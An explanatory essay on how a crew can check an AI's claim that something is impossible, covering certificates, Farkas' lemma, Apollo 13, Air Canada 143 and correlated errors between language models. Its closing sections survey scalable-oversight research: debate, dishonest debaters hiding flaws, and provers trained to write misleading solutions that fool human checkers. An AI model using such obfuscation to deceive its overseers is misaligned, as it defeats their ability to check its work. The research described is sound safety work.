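An accurate AI can't answer that the program will stop, because that answer would keep the program from stopping. So it gives some other answer, and the program stops. A person who assumes the AI is accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that the program stops, even though the AI can never say so. The proof depends on trusting the AI, because otherwise the person couldn't rule out a wrong answer. Building a better AI that can handle this program doesn't help, since someone can write a new program that queries the better AI about whether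 the new program will stop.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, which is closer to the pilot's situation. For any accurate and trusted system of the kind they consider, there is a planning problem in which no sequence of moves reaches the goal. A human can give a short proof of this, but the system can only answer "don't know". They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities, which count as accurate if they are within 0.25 of the true probability.

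Even so, the theorem has little bearing on a single fuel figure. It guarantees that some problems exist on which the system must abstain, and the examples in the proof are programs built to do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts. The amount of propellant in a tank does not depend on the AI's answer. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case and say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. An accurate system would also answer "don't know" to a problem it could not solve, whereas the pilot's AI has answered "impossible". If that answer is false, the likely cause is an ordinary fault, such as a bad sensor or a tank missing from a list.

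## What an AI asserts when it says that something is impossible

A bad sensor would make the AI's answer wrong by putting a false number into the calculation, but if the AI leaves out a tank, the answer will be wrong even though every number it uses may be true. The statement "we cannot keep the pod" contains at least five claims, and some are much easier to test than others. If the pilot hears it as a single claim, she can only accept or reject all of it.

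| Kind of claim | What the AI asserts in the pod example | How the pod or the colleague could come after all |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The tanks hold 4,000 kg of propellant | The gauge reads too low |
| Model | The engine expels exhaust at 3,000 m/s | The engine performs better than its data sheet |
| Calculation | With the pod aboard, the ship's delta-v is 968 m/s | The AI made a slip in the arithmetic |
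| Search | No route home needs less than 1,000 m/s, and the crew cannot lighten the ship enough | The AI overlooked a route, or something the pilot could throw out |
| Judgment | Some margins are too thin to accept, and some things aboard must stay | The pilot would accept a thinner margin, or give up something the AI protected |

The pilot can redo the calculation herself, but she needs a second source, such as the dial on the reserve tank, to check the measurement. The model is harder to check because the exhaust speed probably comes from ground tests, which she cannot repeat without burning propellant she needs, although there will be records of earlier burns. The model may also include all the propellant in the tank, although some usually stays in the tank and pipes and never reaches the engine.

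These three claims are true or false regardless of what anyone wants. The result of the search, however, depends partly on human choices. Physics determines whether a particular plan would get the ship home, but the AI considered only the plans that the search was set up to include. For example, if the program has no entry for the pod's empty shell, it will never propose casting the shell off.

An AI may call a plan impossible because it breaks a safety rule, even when it is physically possible. Suppose the return trip takes 1,000 m/s and the AI requires a reserve of 5 m/s. Without the pod, the ship has 1,009 m/s, which is enough. With the colleague in the cabin and the shell cast off, it has 1,001 m/s. That would complete the trip, but it is 4 m/s short of what the rule requires, so the AI reports that the colleague cannot come. Somebody, perhaps an engineer choosing default settings for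 cargo flights, decided on the 5 m/s reserve, and the AI has applied that decision to a case where following it means the colleague dies. The reserve may still be wise, since an error of well under 1 percent in the propellant figure would use up 5 m/s. But the pilot can only weigh that risk if she knows that the ship has enough propellant to bring the colleague and that the AI rejected the plan because of the reserve.

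### One plan and every plan

If the AI had said that the rescue was possible, it could have given the pilot a plan: bring the colleague into the cabin, cast off the shell and fire the engine at a stated time. She could have gone through the steps and added up the masses. One plan that works proves that a rescue is possible, regardless of how the AI found it or how many bad plans it tried first.

When the AI says that no plan works, it is making a claim about every plan. It cannot prove this by showing the pilot even a thousand plans that fail. If the ship holds 20 loose objects, and each can either stay or go, there are 1,048,576 possible plans. With 30 objects there are more than a billion. But to check any one of them, the pilot only has to add up at most 30 masses and the time it takes to remove each object.

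When an AI reports that something is impossible, it may have a proof that covers every plan, or it may have looked for a plan and found none. A failed search is some evidence, but how much depends on how likely the search was to find a plan if one existed. If exactly one of a million combinations worked, a program that tried 900,000 of them at random would still miss it one time in ten. The AI could say "we cannot keep the pod" in either case, so the pilot should ask whether it has a proof or only a failed search.

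Computer scientists say that a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and to the class co-NP if every true "no" has one. ("Short" and "quickly" mean that the length of the proof and the time to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) *Separation as a proof system* (Farina, 2025), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, discusses the question of whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. If the answer is "yes", the solution itself is a short proof. Every true "no" also has a short proof, though this is much less obvious, and the pilot can use one.

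### Answers that come with a proof

Such a proof is a certificate, which is extra information supplied with an answer that lets someone confirm the answer with far less work than it took to find. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that for complex tasks, only programs that supply certificates, called certifying algorithms, are satisfactory. Someone who receives only an answer usually cannot tell whether a bug has corrupted it. With a certificate, the user or a small separate program called a checker can confirm that the answer is correct for that particular input.

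Their first example is about networks, but it also works with people. Suppose a crew has to split between two cabins and certain pairs refuse to share. If a suitable split exists, the program returns it, and anyone can check the two lists for a pair who refuse to share. If none exists, the program returns a ring of an odd number of people, each of whom refuses to share with the next. In a ring of five, if the first person goes in the left cabin, the second must go in the right, the third in the left, the fourth in the right and the fifth in the left. But the fifth also refuses to share with the first, who is already there. A crew of 20 can be assigned to the cabins in about a million ways, and this ring rules out all of them.

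The person checking only needs to understand why the ring makes a split impossible. A theorem guarantees that such a ring exists whenever no split is possible, but she doesn't need to know the theorem or how the program found the ring.

Unlike the AI's record, a certificate would give the pilot a reason that bears on the claim itself, and Hardwig's layman has no such reason. If she can follow it, she no longer needs to decide whether to trust the AI on that point. McConnell and colleagues note that the method works even if untrusted software on a distant server produced the answer. Even if somebody has tampered with the program, the answer is correct if the certificate passes the check.

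Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher built LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of its programs tests whether a network can be drawn without any lines crossing. According to *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, by Neumann, Schmidt and Rizkallah, this program contained an error that came to light only after years of intensive use. Mehlhorn and Näher then rewrote many of LEDA's programs to return certificates, which separate checkers use to verify the answers. The checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. One program that finds the largest set of pairs in a network has 280 lines, while its checker has 26.

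*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) explains that when a checker is used, an error goes unnoticed only if the program returns a wrong answer and the checker also fails to notice that the certificate is invalid. The checker might have a bug too. For years, defenders of checkers argued that they were simple enough to assume correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) offers a better answer by giving a method for formally proving that a checker is correct.

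McConnell and colleagues add that, besides being simple to check, a certificate must make it easy for the user to understand why it proves the answer. This matters a great deal to a pilot alone in an emergency, who would otherwise still be trusting a machine, though a much simpler one. *GraphTrials* (2024) applies the same idea to visual certificates, which are drawings that prove a property of a network to the person looking at them.

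### A proof that the crew cannot shed enough mass

To keep the pod, the pilot must throw out 389 kg. If the AI replies that she can't do that in time, that claim has a certificate, which depends on a result from around 1900 by the mathematician Gyula Farkas.

Farkas' lemma is about linear inequalities, which are conditions that multiply each unknown by a fixed number, add the results and set a limit on the total. According to the lemma, a set of such conditions has either a solution or a contradiction, but never both, and anyone can expose the contradiction by multiplying some of the conditions by positive numbers and adding them together. In an example from Carleton University, three conditions on three unknowns look compatible, but adding them, with the second counted twice, gives the result that 0 is at least 2.

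Half of the lemma is obvious. True statements can't add up to a false one, so if the sum is false, the conditions can't all hold. The pilot needs only this half. The other half, that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution, is harder to prove. *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (Dvorak and Kolmogorov, 2024) proves several theorems of this kind in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

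Suppose the engine must fire in 100 minutes, and there are two kinds of thing the pilot can throw out. Stores, such as food, are loose and take her 0.1 minutes per kilogram, but she may throw out no more than 150 kg of them. Equipment has to be unbolted and takes 0.5 minutes per kilogram. Let S be the kilograms of stores she throws out and E the kilograms of equipment. Her two limits are:

Time: 0.1 S + 0.5 E ≤ 100

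Stores: S ≤ 150

The AI tells her to multiply the time limit by 2 and the stores limit by 0.8, and then to add them:

2 × time: 0.2 S + E ≤ 200

0.8 × stores: 0.8 S ≤ 120

Sum: S + E ≤ 320

S + E is the total she throws out, so she can shed at most 320 kg, however she divides her time. She needs to shed 389 kg. To put this in Farkas' form, she can add the requirement that S + E be at least 389. The three conditions together then imply that 389 is no more than 320, which is false.

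The pilot can confirm all this with a pencil in a minute or two, without knowing how the AI chose 2 and 0.8. She can also confirm that the AI hasn't underestimated how much she can shed. Throwing out 150 kg of stores takes 15 minutes, and in the remaining 85 minutes she can remove 170 kg of equipment, for a total of 320 kg. The certificate proves that she can't shed more, so 320 kg is the maximum.

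As long as the two limits are right and no multiplier is negative, badly chosen multipliers can give her a limit too weak to prove the AI's claim, but not a false one. Multipliers of 3 and 0.7, for example, would have given S + 1.5 E ≤ 405, which is true but only proves that she can't shed more than 405 kg. It doesn't settle whether she can shed 389 kg.

The multipliers also show what would have to change. Each extra minute lets her shed 2 kg more, and each extra kilogram of stores that she may throw out adds 0.8 kg to the total. She is 69 kg short, so about 35 more minutes would be enough. She can now ask whether the engine could fire 35 minutes later, instead of whether to believe the AI. Being told "we cannot keep the pod" gave her no reason to ask that. The answer might still be no, if the later departure needs a route that uses much more fuel.

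Ordinary software can produce certificates like this. CGAL's *Linear and Quadratic Programming Solver*, part of a library of geometric algorithms, comes with a sample program that extracts and verifies a proof that a problem has no solution. The sample uses exact arithmetic, which matters because fast solvers usually round their numbers. McConnell and colleagues describe a way to get both speed and certainty, in which a solver finds the answer with rounded numbers and a second step certifies it with exact fractions. A language model could pass the problem to a solver and give the pilot the two multipliers that came back, so it wouldn't need to invent them itself.

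### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that a conclusion follows from its premises, but any of those premises could still be wrong. The pilot now knows that she can't shed 389 kg if she has 100 minutes, equipment takes her 0.5 minutes per kilogram, she may throw out no more than 150 kg of stores, and there is nothing else to throw out.

For instance, the 0.5 minutes is an estimate of how fast she works, and she may soon know more about that than the AI does. If she can remove a kilogram of equipment in 0.35 minutes, she can shed about 393 kg in the time available, and the pod can come. The limit on stores, by contrast, probably reflects somebody's judgment of how much food two people should have on the way home. Once that judgment enters the calculation as the number 150, the AI uses it just as it would a fact about the ship, and the final sum doesn't show which limits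 came from physics and which from a person's preferences.

A certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts a list. The checker has to compare the output with a copy of the original list that the program could not alter, because the output might be in order but missing half the entries. The pilot should likewise compare the AI's premises with what she knows about the ship, because checking the calculation won't reveal whether the AI has misstated the problem, by accident or to mislead her.

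But the certificate makes this comparison easier, because the AI has to state its premises before anyone can check the proof. Mehlhorn and Näher found that writing checkers exposed assumptions they hadn't noticed in their own specifications. One early program, for example, had assumed that every point in a network was connected to at least one other. On the ship, the pilot would see a list of stores and equipment that doesn't include the pod shell. If she can get her colleague out of the shell and cast it off, the certificate is still valid but no longer applies to her situation.

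The pilot asked whether the ship could get home with the pod by any means, but the certificate proves only that throwing out stores and equipment won't be enough. If she sheds the full 320 kg, the ship will be only about 6 m/s short, and she will then need another 27 kg of propellant from the reserve tank instead of 154 kg. An AI that considered each remedy separately might correctly report that neither was enough, and miss that the two together would save the colleague.

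The rocket equation itself would not prevent the AI from certifying a combination like this. Although the equation contains a logarithm, it reduces to a linear condition when the exhaust speed and the required velocity change of 1,000 m/s are fixed. The propellant must have at least 0.3956 times the mass of everything else aboard. The AI could add that condition to the others and cover both remedies in one sum.

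It is much harder to certify that 1,000 m/s is the minimum. If the AI claims that a certain route needs 1,000 m/s, another computer can check this by simulating the route. But the claim that no route needs less covers every possible departure time, direction and sequence of burns. Gravity's pull changes as the ship and planets move, so the conditions aren't linear and Farkas' lemma doesn't apply. Many nonlinear trajectory problems have no known short certificate. The same difficulty arises outside spaceflight. McConnell and colleagues point out that a problem can have short, quickly checked certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers only if it belongs to both NP and co-NP. Even for a set of simple true-or-false conditions, the usual kind of proof that they conflict can be exponentially long.

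They also prove that, in principle, every formally verified program can supply a certificate. But their certificate includes the program's text, its proof of correctness and a full record of the computation. They admit that this isn't practical, and it would be no use to a pilot with 100 minutes.

An AI can sometimes show that something is impossible by proving a limit on the best possible answer. One team used this approach to prove that it had found the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. There were too many possible trips to check one by one, so the team divided them into groups and proved that no group contained a shorter trip. An AI might use an argument about energy to prove that every route home needs at least a certain change in velocity. If that minimum were 970 m/s, the ship could not get home with the pod, because it has only 968 m/s with the pod. If the minimum were 950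 m/s, a route that needs between 950 and 968 m/s might still exist.

The AI may be able to prove that the crew can't shed enough mass, but only be able to report that it found no route that needs less fuel. It should word these two claims differently. For the second, it could say how many routes it compared and what kinds it left out. If it says only "We cannot keep the pod", the pilot won't know to focus her doubts on the weaker claim.

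### "The Cold Equations" and the missing margin

Tom Godwin's *The Cold Equations* is the best-known story of a pilot who accepts a verdict like this. Barton is flying serum to six men who will die of fever without it, and his small ship has little more fuel than the trip requires. A heat gauge reveals a stowaway in the supply closet, Marilyn Cross, who is 18 and wants to visit her brother. The regulations require him to eject any stowaway at once. In Lightspeed's reprint, Barton reasons that her extra weight will use up the fuel before the ship can land, so if she stays, she will die anyway, along with him and the six men. She walks into the airlock and he opens the outer door.

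Barton's argument contains the same five kinds of claim. The measurement is Marilyn's weight, 110 pounds, which he reads off her identification disk. The model and the calculation come from the computers of the cruiser that launched him, and Godwin describes these computers as precise and accurate. When Marilyn's brother asks by radio whether "the computers had the correct data", Barton answers that he would never let this happen if he weren't sure. The brother learns how confident Barton is, but Barton has no check to offer him.

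The search for alternatives is the weakest part. Barton calls the cruiser, which can't turn back, and there is no other within forty light-years. But the story never shows him looking for something else to throw out. Godwin states the physical law that a given amount of fuel will carry the ship safely, but not the ship plus an extra mass x. That law doesn't require x to be Marilyn, so the ship could equally well lose 110 pounds of something else.

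In *A Fresh Look at "Cold Equations"*, an essay from the winter of 2021–22, Danny Sichel argues that this failure is the point of the story. The means of saving the girl were aboard, in his view, but Barton wasn't creative or stubborn enough to put them together. Other writers have proposed solutions. In a 1991 story by Don Sakers, the pilot and the stowaway sacrifice their legs. Godwin apparently had some solutions too. Sichel repeats an account in which the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, sent the manuscript back three times because Godwin kept finding ingenious ways to save the girl. Each of those endings contained a plan that worked, and one such plan is enough to refute the claim that none exists. An author can rule out these plans by rewriting the ship, but the pilot with the pod has no reason to think that anyone has ruled them out in her case.

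In his 2014 column *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard*, Cory Doctorow objects to the story's premises. He argues that its equations are not the work of physics because they are "parameterized by human beings". Somebody chose to operate a ship with no autopilot and no safety margin. He calls the story an example of moral hazard, the economist's term for a rule that encourages people to behave badly. If an emergency excuses the people who left out the margin, they have less reason to provide one next time.

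Doctorow overstates some of the details. Godwin's ship does have a small surplus of fuel, intended for bad conditions in the atmosphere, and the explorers had their own serum until a tornado destroyed it. But the surplus supports his main point, because somebody must have decided how large it should be and what it was for. The regulation was also stricter than the physics. It required Barton to eject Marilyn immediately, but when he reduced the ship's deceleration and had the computers calculate how long she could stay, the answer was another hour.

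Tim Livengood, a reader who commented on Sichel's essay, gives the obvious reply that the designers could or should have provided more margin, but they didn't, and the pilot has to deal with the ship he has. Another reader, Lis Carey, answers that Barton could have checked the ship before launch, when he could have sent Marilyn back into the cruiser alive. She adds that a lock, or a sign warning of the danger, would have kept Marilyn out.

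Livengood is right about Barton's position after launch. Blaming the designers doesn't add fuel, and Carey's suggestions, though sensible, come too late for Marilyn. But Livengood's reply applies only to limits that nobody aboard can change. Barton changed a different kind of limit when he broke the regulations to reduce the deceleration. The pod pilot can't change how much propellant was loaded before departure, but the 150 kg limit on stores is a human decision. If the trip is short enough for two people to survive on less food, she could raise that limit to about 237 kg and shed the full 389 kg within the original 100 minutes.

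## Checks a crew can make in the time it has

There is no certificate for the propellant gauge reading or for the claim that every route home needs at least 1,000 m/s. If the pilot has ten minutes, she can still test the AI's answer in several ways. Each test will expose some errors and miss others, so she needs some idea of how the AI might have gone wrong before she picks one.

An independent check does not share the inputs, assumptions or method that could have made the first answer wrong. A check can therefore be independent of one error but not of another. For example, if the crew repeats the AI's sum with the same gauge readings, they can catch an arithmetic error but not a faulty gauge.

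| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate by hand | A wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point | Anything smaller than the roughness of the estimate |
| Raw readings compared over time | A stuck sensor or a leak | A gauge that is always wrong by the same amount |
| Asking which input would reverse the answer | A verdict that does not depend on the stated figures | Anything missing from the AI's version of the problem |
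| A problem with a known answer | A wrong formula, or a calculation the AI never ran | A wrong input in today's problem |
| Asking the ground | Slips made in haste | Wrong readings that the crew passes on |
| Asking a second system | Faults peculiar to the first system | Faults that both systems share |

### Four checks at the controls

For a rough estimate, the pilot can do without the logarithm. She multiplies the exhaust speed by the propellant and divides by the ship's average mass during the burn:

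With the pod: 3,000 × 4,000 / 12,500 = 960 m/s

Without the pod: 3,000 × 4,000 / 12,000 = 1,000 m/s

The exact figures are 968 and 1,009, so the shortcut's results are less than 1 percent too low. If the AI had given 500 or 2,000 m/s, she would know at once that something was badly wrong. But the ship's margin without the pod is also less than 1 percent, so she couldn't tell from the rough figure alone whether the ship would get home.

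A crew can take readings over time to see whether a gauge is responding to anything. Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues (2020), in *Day 3, part 3* of their annotated transcript, describe how the Apollo 13 crew did this in April 1970, after an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the Moon. The pressure in the remaining tank fell from 300 to 200 pounds per square inch in ten minutes. Mission control's data and the tank's temperature, a different quantity, both agreed with the crew's gauge. A controller, Clint Burton, then forecast that the pressure would reach 100 in 18 minutes, and about 15 minutes later the astronaut Jack Swigert reported that it was nearly there. Controllers also expected the last fuel cell, which turned the oxygen into electricity, to fail at about that pressure, but it ran for nearly half an hour longer. The readings were good evidence of a leak, but they didn't show how little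 oxygen a fuel cell could run on.

The pilot could compare her gauge with the engine's log. Suppose the ship set out with 10,000 kg of propellant and the log shows that the engine has burned 6,060 kg. That leaves 3,940 kg, not the 4,000 kg on the gauge, and with less than 3,956 kg the ship can't get home even without the pod. But a 1 percent error in the log would explain the difference. She would have a good reason to throw out mass, though she wouldn't know whether the gauge or the log was wrong. The comparison is worthless if the ship calculates the gauge reading from the same log.

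She can also ask the AI which input change would reverse its answer, and then test that change. The AI should tell her that the pod can come if the mass without propellant is 10,111 kg or less. She then repeats her question with a mass of 9,900 kg instead of 10,500 kg. If the AI still answers that the ship cannot return, its answer did not come from the calculation she had in mind. Perhaps a language model wrote the answer without running any calculation, or the program applies a rule that the answer doesn't mention. This test won't reveal a forgotten reserve tank, because the AI can only vary the inputs it has.

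The pilot can test the AI's method by giving it a problem with a known answer. For example, the ship's records might show that an earlier burn reduced the ship's mass from 16,000 to 15,000 kg and changed its speed by 194 m/s. She gives the AI the two masses and asks for the change in speed. If it answers 635, it is probably working in feet per second. She should also ask about one past return that succeeded and one that clearly could not have, because an AI that called every return impossible would pass a test containing only impossible cases. Even if the AI gets every answer right, she still won't know whether the tank holds 4,000 kg today.

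### Apollo 13 and the ground

Lovell, the commander of Apollo 13, asked mission control for a much narrower check. The command module, Odyssey, was about to lose power, so the crew were moving into the lunar module, Aquarius, and had to set Aquarius's guidance system to match Odyssey's. Each craft had a platform that gyroscopes held steady while the craft turned around it, and three angles recorded how far the craft had turned. Because the two craft were docked nose to nose and used different axes, Lovell had to convert Odyssey's angles by hand before using them in Aquarius.

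Odyssey's angles were 355.57, 167.78 and 351.87 degrees, and there was a correction of minus 2 degrees for the way the craft had docked. The figures that the crew entered in Aquarius fit these sums:

300 − 2 − 355.57 = −57.57, and adding a full turn of 360 gives 302.43

167.78 + 180 = 347.78

360 − 351.87 = 8.13

Lovell radioed the original angles and the correction to Houston and asked mission control to "double check my arithmetic". Jack Lousma, who spoke to the crew for mission control, read them back. Just over three minutes after the request, he told Lovell that the arithmetic looked good. Five minutes after that, he passed up the order to shut down Odyssey's computer. (The film *Apollo 13* has engineers checking the figures with slide rules, which, as Woods and colleagues point out, are for multiplication and not addition.)

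Lovell was afraid that he had made a slip under stress, and sending the controllers his inputs so they could redo the conversion from the beginning was a good way to check. They knew the procedure and were not trying to start up one spacecraft while another failed. But they used his figures, and if he had copied an angle wrongly from Odyssey's display, a controller who relied on that figure would have confirmed the wrong result.

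Correct arithmetic also didn't guarantee a correct alignment. Two minutes later, Lovell read out new angles from both craft. Converting Odyssey's new angles in the same way gives figures that differ by up to 2.5 degrees from those Aquarius displayed, perhaps because the spacecraft had drifted between readings. Houston calculated small corrections for the gyroscopes.

Mission control later planned a check that did not depend on Odyssey's angles. According to the Apollo Flight Journal, Aquarius's computer would turn the spacecraft until the Sun should appear in the telescope, and an astronaut would then look. If the Sun was within 1 degree (about twice its width) of the expected place, the platform was good enough for the engine burn that would speed the crew home. Otherwise, the crew would realign it using the Earth and the Sun. An error in Lovell's sums, the copied angles or the gyroscopes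 would have made the Sun appear in the wrong place. The platform passed, and the crew used it for the burn.

Even this check needed care. In the Spacelog transcript, Houston warns that the autopilot would let the spacecraft wander by 1.4 degrees, more than the error the crew were looking for, so they had to wait until their needles passed through zero before judging where the Sun was. On another occasion, Spacelog shows the crew worrying that a display did not match the angles Houston had sent. Vance Brand, speaking for mission control, explained that the two sets of numbers measured different things and should not match. A pilot who finds that two figures disagree should therefore check that they describe the same quantity before concluding that one is wrong.

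Ground controllers can make mistakes too. Soon after confirming Lovell's arithmetic, mission control had Swigert switch off Odyssey's attitude control, which kept the spacecraft pointing the right way, before Aquarius's thrusters were ready to take over. For about five minutes nothing was steering the spacecraft. Gene Kranz, one of the flight directors, later admitted this was a blatant operational error. The controllers were skilled and had plenty of data, but they were giving instructions to two spacecraft at once and lost track of the order of the steps.

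### The same wrong factor on Air Canada 143

On July 23, 1983, several people checked the fuel on an Air Canada Boeing 767 and agreed on a figure more than twice the true one. Flight 143 was going from Montreal to Edmonton with a stop in Ottawa. Its fuel gauges were blank, and under the airline's rules it should not have left. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985), by the judge who led the inquiry, reconstructs how the crew and the technicians tried to work out the fuel by hand.

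They measured the depth of fuel in two tanks with sticks and used a table to convert it to litres, which gave them 7,682 litres. The flight plan called for 22,300 kg. To convert litres to weight, First Officer Maurice Quintal asked the man fuelling the aircraft for the "specific gravity" and was given 1.77, which is the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. Most of Air Canada's aircraft measured fuel in pounds, but the new 767 measured it in kilograms.

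| Step | As the crew worked it | Correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel aboard, by volume | 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Fuel aboard, by weight | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms | 13,597 pounds ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Still needed | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703, taken for kilograms | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 4,916 litres | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 20,036 litres |

The fueller suggested rounding up to 5,000 litres. The aircraft then had 12,682 litres, which weighed about 22,450 pounds, or 10,200 kg. The crew believed they had about 22,450 kg.

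Two technicians, Rodrigue Bourbeau and a colleague named Ouellet, started their own calculations alongside Quintal's. Captain Robert Pearson went over the sum with his hand-held flight computer and rightly said the arithmetic was correct. Ouellet had an idea that the result should be roughly halved to get kilograms, but he didn't know the exact figure, ran out of paper and left the sum to the others.

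In Ottawa the crew had the fuel measured again. Different technicians measured 11,430 litres, and a different fueller gave a factor of 1.78. Pearson multiplied them and got a little over 20,000, which was about what he expected after the short first leg, so he accepted it. The two results agreed because they contained the same mistake, and the agreement made the crew more confident. The engines stopped on the way to Edmonton. Pearson, who was also a glider pilot, landed the aircraft without power on a disused air base at Gimli in Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

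The crews of Apollo 13 and Air Canada 143 both had someone else repeat a calculation with the original figures. This worked for Lovell because the people in Houston knew how to convert the angles and he was mainly worried about a slip in the conversion. It failed in Montreal because the arithmetic was correct but the conversion factor was wrong, and nobody involved had been trained to convert litres to kilograms. Having another person use the same factor, or measuring the fuel in litres again, added no protection. The check needed a source for the factor other than the fuelling slip.

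The flight manual aboard was such a source, and it gave a specific gravity of 0.80. Anyone who remembered that a litre of water weighs a kilogram could also have noticed that a litre of jet fuel, which floats on water, can't weigh 1.77 kg. The check didn't need much time either. That same morning in Edmonton, Captain John Weir and his first officer checked the fuel correctly by hand in about a minute and a half, because Weir knew from experience that the factor was about 0.8. The fueller there, Paul Wood, had also worked out the load himself, as he routinely did so that his truck wouldn't run short.

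*Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety*, a later part of the inquiry's report, lists the changes that Air Canada made. Flight crew and maintenance staff must now each read the sticks and calculate the weight before they compare results. New charts convert centimetres directly to kilograms, which removes the step where the error arose. Both groups would still make the same error if a chart were wrong, so it is important that Air Canada also added a check for gross errors and a comparison of the fuel truck's figure for fuel delivered with the change in the fuel aboard. The report also recommends training fuellers to calculate the load independently, as Wood did.

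### What a second AI adds

A second AI can repeat the first one's error, as the second fuel check in Ottawa did. If both use the same propellant reading and list of tanks, they will share any error in those inputs, however different their software is. Even with correct inputs, two language models may make the same mistake because they were trained on much the same text or by similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found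 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives better marks to models that resemble it. In the emergency tests by Yuan and colleagues (2026), several models departed from the aircraft handbook for the same mistaken reasons. Picking the two best systems available could therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two AIs are each wrong on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time and both are right 81 percent of the time, so when they agree they are wrong in about 1.2 percent of cases. Now suppose that whenever the first is wrong, the second has a 50 percent chance of being wrong as well. Both are then wrong 5 percent of the time and right 85 percent of the time, and when they agree they are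 wrong in about 5.6 percent of cases. The second opinion still helps, but it removes less than half of the original 10 percent risk. (The 50 percent is invented. It isn't the same measure as Kim and colleagues' 60 percent, which covers only questions that both models got wrong.)

The pilot can also ask each AI for the propellant mass, the dry mass and the required delta-v, as well as its verdict. Two AIs can both wrongly answer "impossible" for different reasons, but errors with different causes will usually produce different numbers.

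She should also be careful about what she shows the second AI. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how language models treat another program's findings. The models had to decide whether code contained a security flaw, and some received false notes about the code. These notes either assured the model that a missing safety check was present or warned that an existing one was missing. Across eleven model configurations from four vendors, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the safety check and found it.

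If the same holds for spacecraft, passing on the first AI's remark that "all tanks are included" is more dangerous than passing on a warning that one might be missing. The second AI would do better to start from the raw readings. Liu and Gao showed that one false statement can bias models from different companies in the same direction, but they did not measure how often two models make the same mistake, and they tested only isolated functions in C and C++.

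Telling the second AI to be sceptical may not be enough. In the same experiments, an instruction to treat assurances as claims to verify looked promising at first but failed on new examples. A better method was to have the model check each claim in a separate request and then show it which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and another's by about half as much, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The pilot could copy this method by asking "Is there any tank that is not on this list?" separately, before she mentions the pod.

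It may be best for the pilot to ask a second AI for a plan that gets everyone home, rather than whether the first AI is right. She can check a plan herself, so it doesn't matter how many errors the two systems share. If the second AI finds no plan, however, it may have missed the same options as the first.

### Debate and training for a weaker checker

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a general method based on this kind of opposition, called AI safety via debate. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides who wins. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. If one AI said that the crew could not shed enough mass, its opponent could point to the pod's shell, and the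 pilot could go and look at it.

In theory, debate can go further than certificates. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains everything in NP and co-NP and is probably much larger. Real debaters, however, might miss a working route that perfect ones would find.

The experiments have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48 percent without help to 76 percent, and human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 percent. An important aid to the judges was a tool that verified the debaters' quotations from the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et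 al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate consistently beat having a single AI argue for an answer. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but otherwise the results varied by task.

A judge has trouble overseeing a much more capable model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues rated models in several games on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, a lead at which a chess player would be expected to score about ten points in eleven games, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 percent of the time. The other three methods they tested each succeeded less than 14 percent of the time.

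A dishonest debater can also win by breaking a false claim into a hundred plausible steps, with a flaw in one of them that even an honest opponent can't locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how probable each of these is. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent has, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. That condition would be hard to confirm when the verdict depends on less than 1 percent of the propellant.

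Prover-verifier training sets one model against another before an emergency occurs. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, to judge whether they were correct. In some rounds the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over time the verifier became harder to fool, and the solutions the prover wrote when rewarded for correct ones became easier to follow.

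The researchers then gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. People became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, while a model trained only to get correct answers wrote solutions that people found harder to check. But people also became worse at spotting errors in the deliberately misleading solutions, so the pilot would need to know whether the solution she had was written to help or to mislead her.

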